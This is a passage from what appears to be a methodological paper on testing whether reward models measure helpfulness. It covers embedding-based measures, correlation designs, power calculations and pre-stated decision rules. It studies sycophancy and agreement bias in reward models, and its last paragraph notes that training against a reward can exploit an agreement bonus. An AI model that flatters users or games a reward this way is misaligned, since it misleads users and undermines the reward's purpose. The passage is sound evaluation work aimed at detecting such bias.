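Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a more radical change. They convert each response of a language model into a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings, then define nine evaluation measures as distances or regions in that space. For example, if a researcher words a prompt in $V$ equivalent ways, the model's instability is the average distance of its responses $o_v$ from their center $\bar o$:

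$$\text{PIS} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \lVert o_v - \bar o \rVert.$$

They group the measures into three dimensions: instability, position and coverage. Methods such as paraphrasing, translation and assigning the model a persona form the other side of their matrix.

Nobody has yet tested the framework on data. The paper contains only definitions and arguments, and leaves empirical work for the future. It describes the three dimensions as orthogonal, but that is an assumption until someone measures them. It also splits an observed shift into a part due to the trait, a part due to the method, and error, but one observed shift can't determine all three. The proposed matrix contains distances, shifts and coverage rates instead of correlations, so Campbell and Fiske's comparisons don't apply to it directly.

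The framework would also be hard to use for helpfulness. Sakhawat and colleagues exclude arithmetic and code because changing one character can completely change the meaning, and the café's budget has the same problem, since a single number makes it wrong. They measure judge bias as the share of irrelevant edits that change a judge's verdict. This is one minus the invariance that Chen and colleagues measured, so it also needs to be paired with a test of sensitivity.

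### Responses or models?

A researcher could correlate scores for individual responses or average scores for whole language models, but these analyses test different claims. A reward model is meant to compare responses to the same prompt, so a claim that it measures helpfulness is a claim about responses.

Averages across models can make different qualities look alike, as they probably did on Arena-Hard Auto. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied ordinary factor analysis to a large collection of benchmark results and found a dominant factor that seemed to represent model size. In a study of reward models, helpfulness and fluency could also correlate across language models because both vary with model size, even if the reward model separates them well within each prompt.

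There are also few models to study. Contreras built a multitrait-multimethod matrix by correlating five traits from the new questionnaire with the Big Five personality traits across 25 models. The largest correlation was .53, and none of the 25 correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. By the usual formula, the 95% interval around .53 runs from about .17 to .76, so the true correlation could be weak or strong. Contreras concludes that a matrix of this size has almost no power to test single correlations and estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

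Even 50 models may provide less information than 50 independent models would, because models from the same developer often share training data and methods. When Contreras removed OpenAI's four models, the new verbosity factor had a similarity of .61 to the original, below the .95 usually required to call two factors equivalent.

Responses are much easier to collect, but responses to the same prompt aren't independent either, and a reward model's scores are comparable only within a prompt. The researcher can solve both problems by taking two ordinary responses to each prompt, in random order, and using the difference between their scores as one observation. The researcher then calculates the same difference for each partner measure.

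The number of prompts needed depends on the analysis. Marsh and colleagues suggest more than 200 cases for fitting a factor model, and they recommend simulating the planned study to check its power. Comparing correlations takes more prompts. Suppose the reward correlates .55 with rated helpfulness and .45 with rated agreeableness, and the two ratings correlate .35 with each other. By a standard approximation, detecting the difference between .55 and .45 with 80% power requires about 680 prompts. A study of 200 prompts could easily miss the difference, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the reward tracks both equally.

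The crossed experiment needs a separate calculation. If the effect of agreement varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 630 prompts give a margin of error of

$$1.96 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{630}} \approx 0.12.$$

The estimate of 0.9 would then have an interval from 0.78 to 1.02. Halving this margin would take four times as many prompts.

### Decision rules

The researcher should publish the rules for passing and failing before scoring any responses. Fein and colleagues did something similar when they tested how reward models treat uncertainty. They specified that a direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged incorrect answer, and a direct incorrect answer. All five reward models reversed the last two, scoring incorrect answers higher without a hedge than with one. This result was harder to explain away because the researchers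 had stated the order first.

An order alone would be too lenient for the café test, because the invented reward model ranks both helpful versions above both unhelpful ones. The rules also have to limit the size of the effects. A reasonable set might be:

1. *Convergence.* The reward's latent correlations with task success and rated helpfulness both have lower limits above .50.
2. *Discrimination.* The reward correlates at least .10 more with rated helpfulness than with any rated rival, and the 95% interval for each difference excludes zero.
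3. *Agreement.* In the crossed responses, the upper limit for the effect of agreement is below 20% of the effect of helpfulness.
4. *Sycophancy.* Agreeing with a false claim doesn't raise the reward.
5. *Fluency.* The effect of fluency meets the same 20% limit.

The invented reward model clearly fails the agreement rule, since its ratio is 90%. If another model's ratio were 15%, with an interval from 8% to 24%, the result would be inconclusive, and the researcher would need more prompts. Without this third category, a reward model could pass only because the study was too small to detect a problem.

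The 20% limit is a judgment about risk, not a statistical constant. A developer who uses the reward only to choose between two drafts might accept a higher limit, because the choice is restricted to what the drafts contain. The limit should be lower if the developer trains a language model against the reward, because training can find responses that earn the agreement bonus in ways the test doesn't cover. In that case, the developer should also repeat the test on responses from the trained model.
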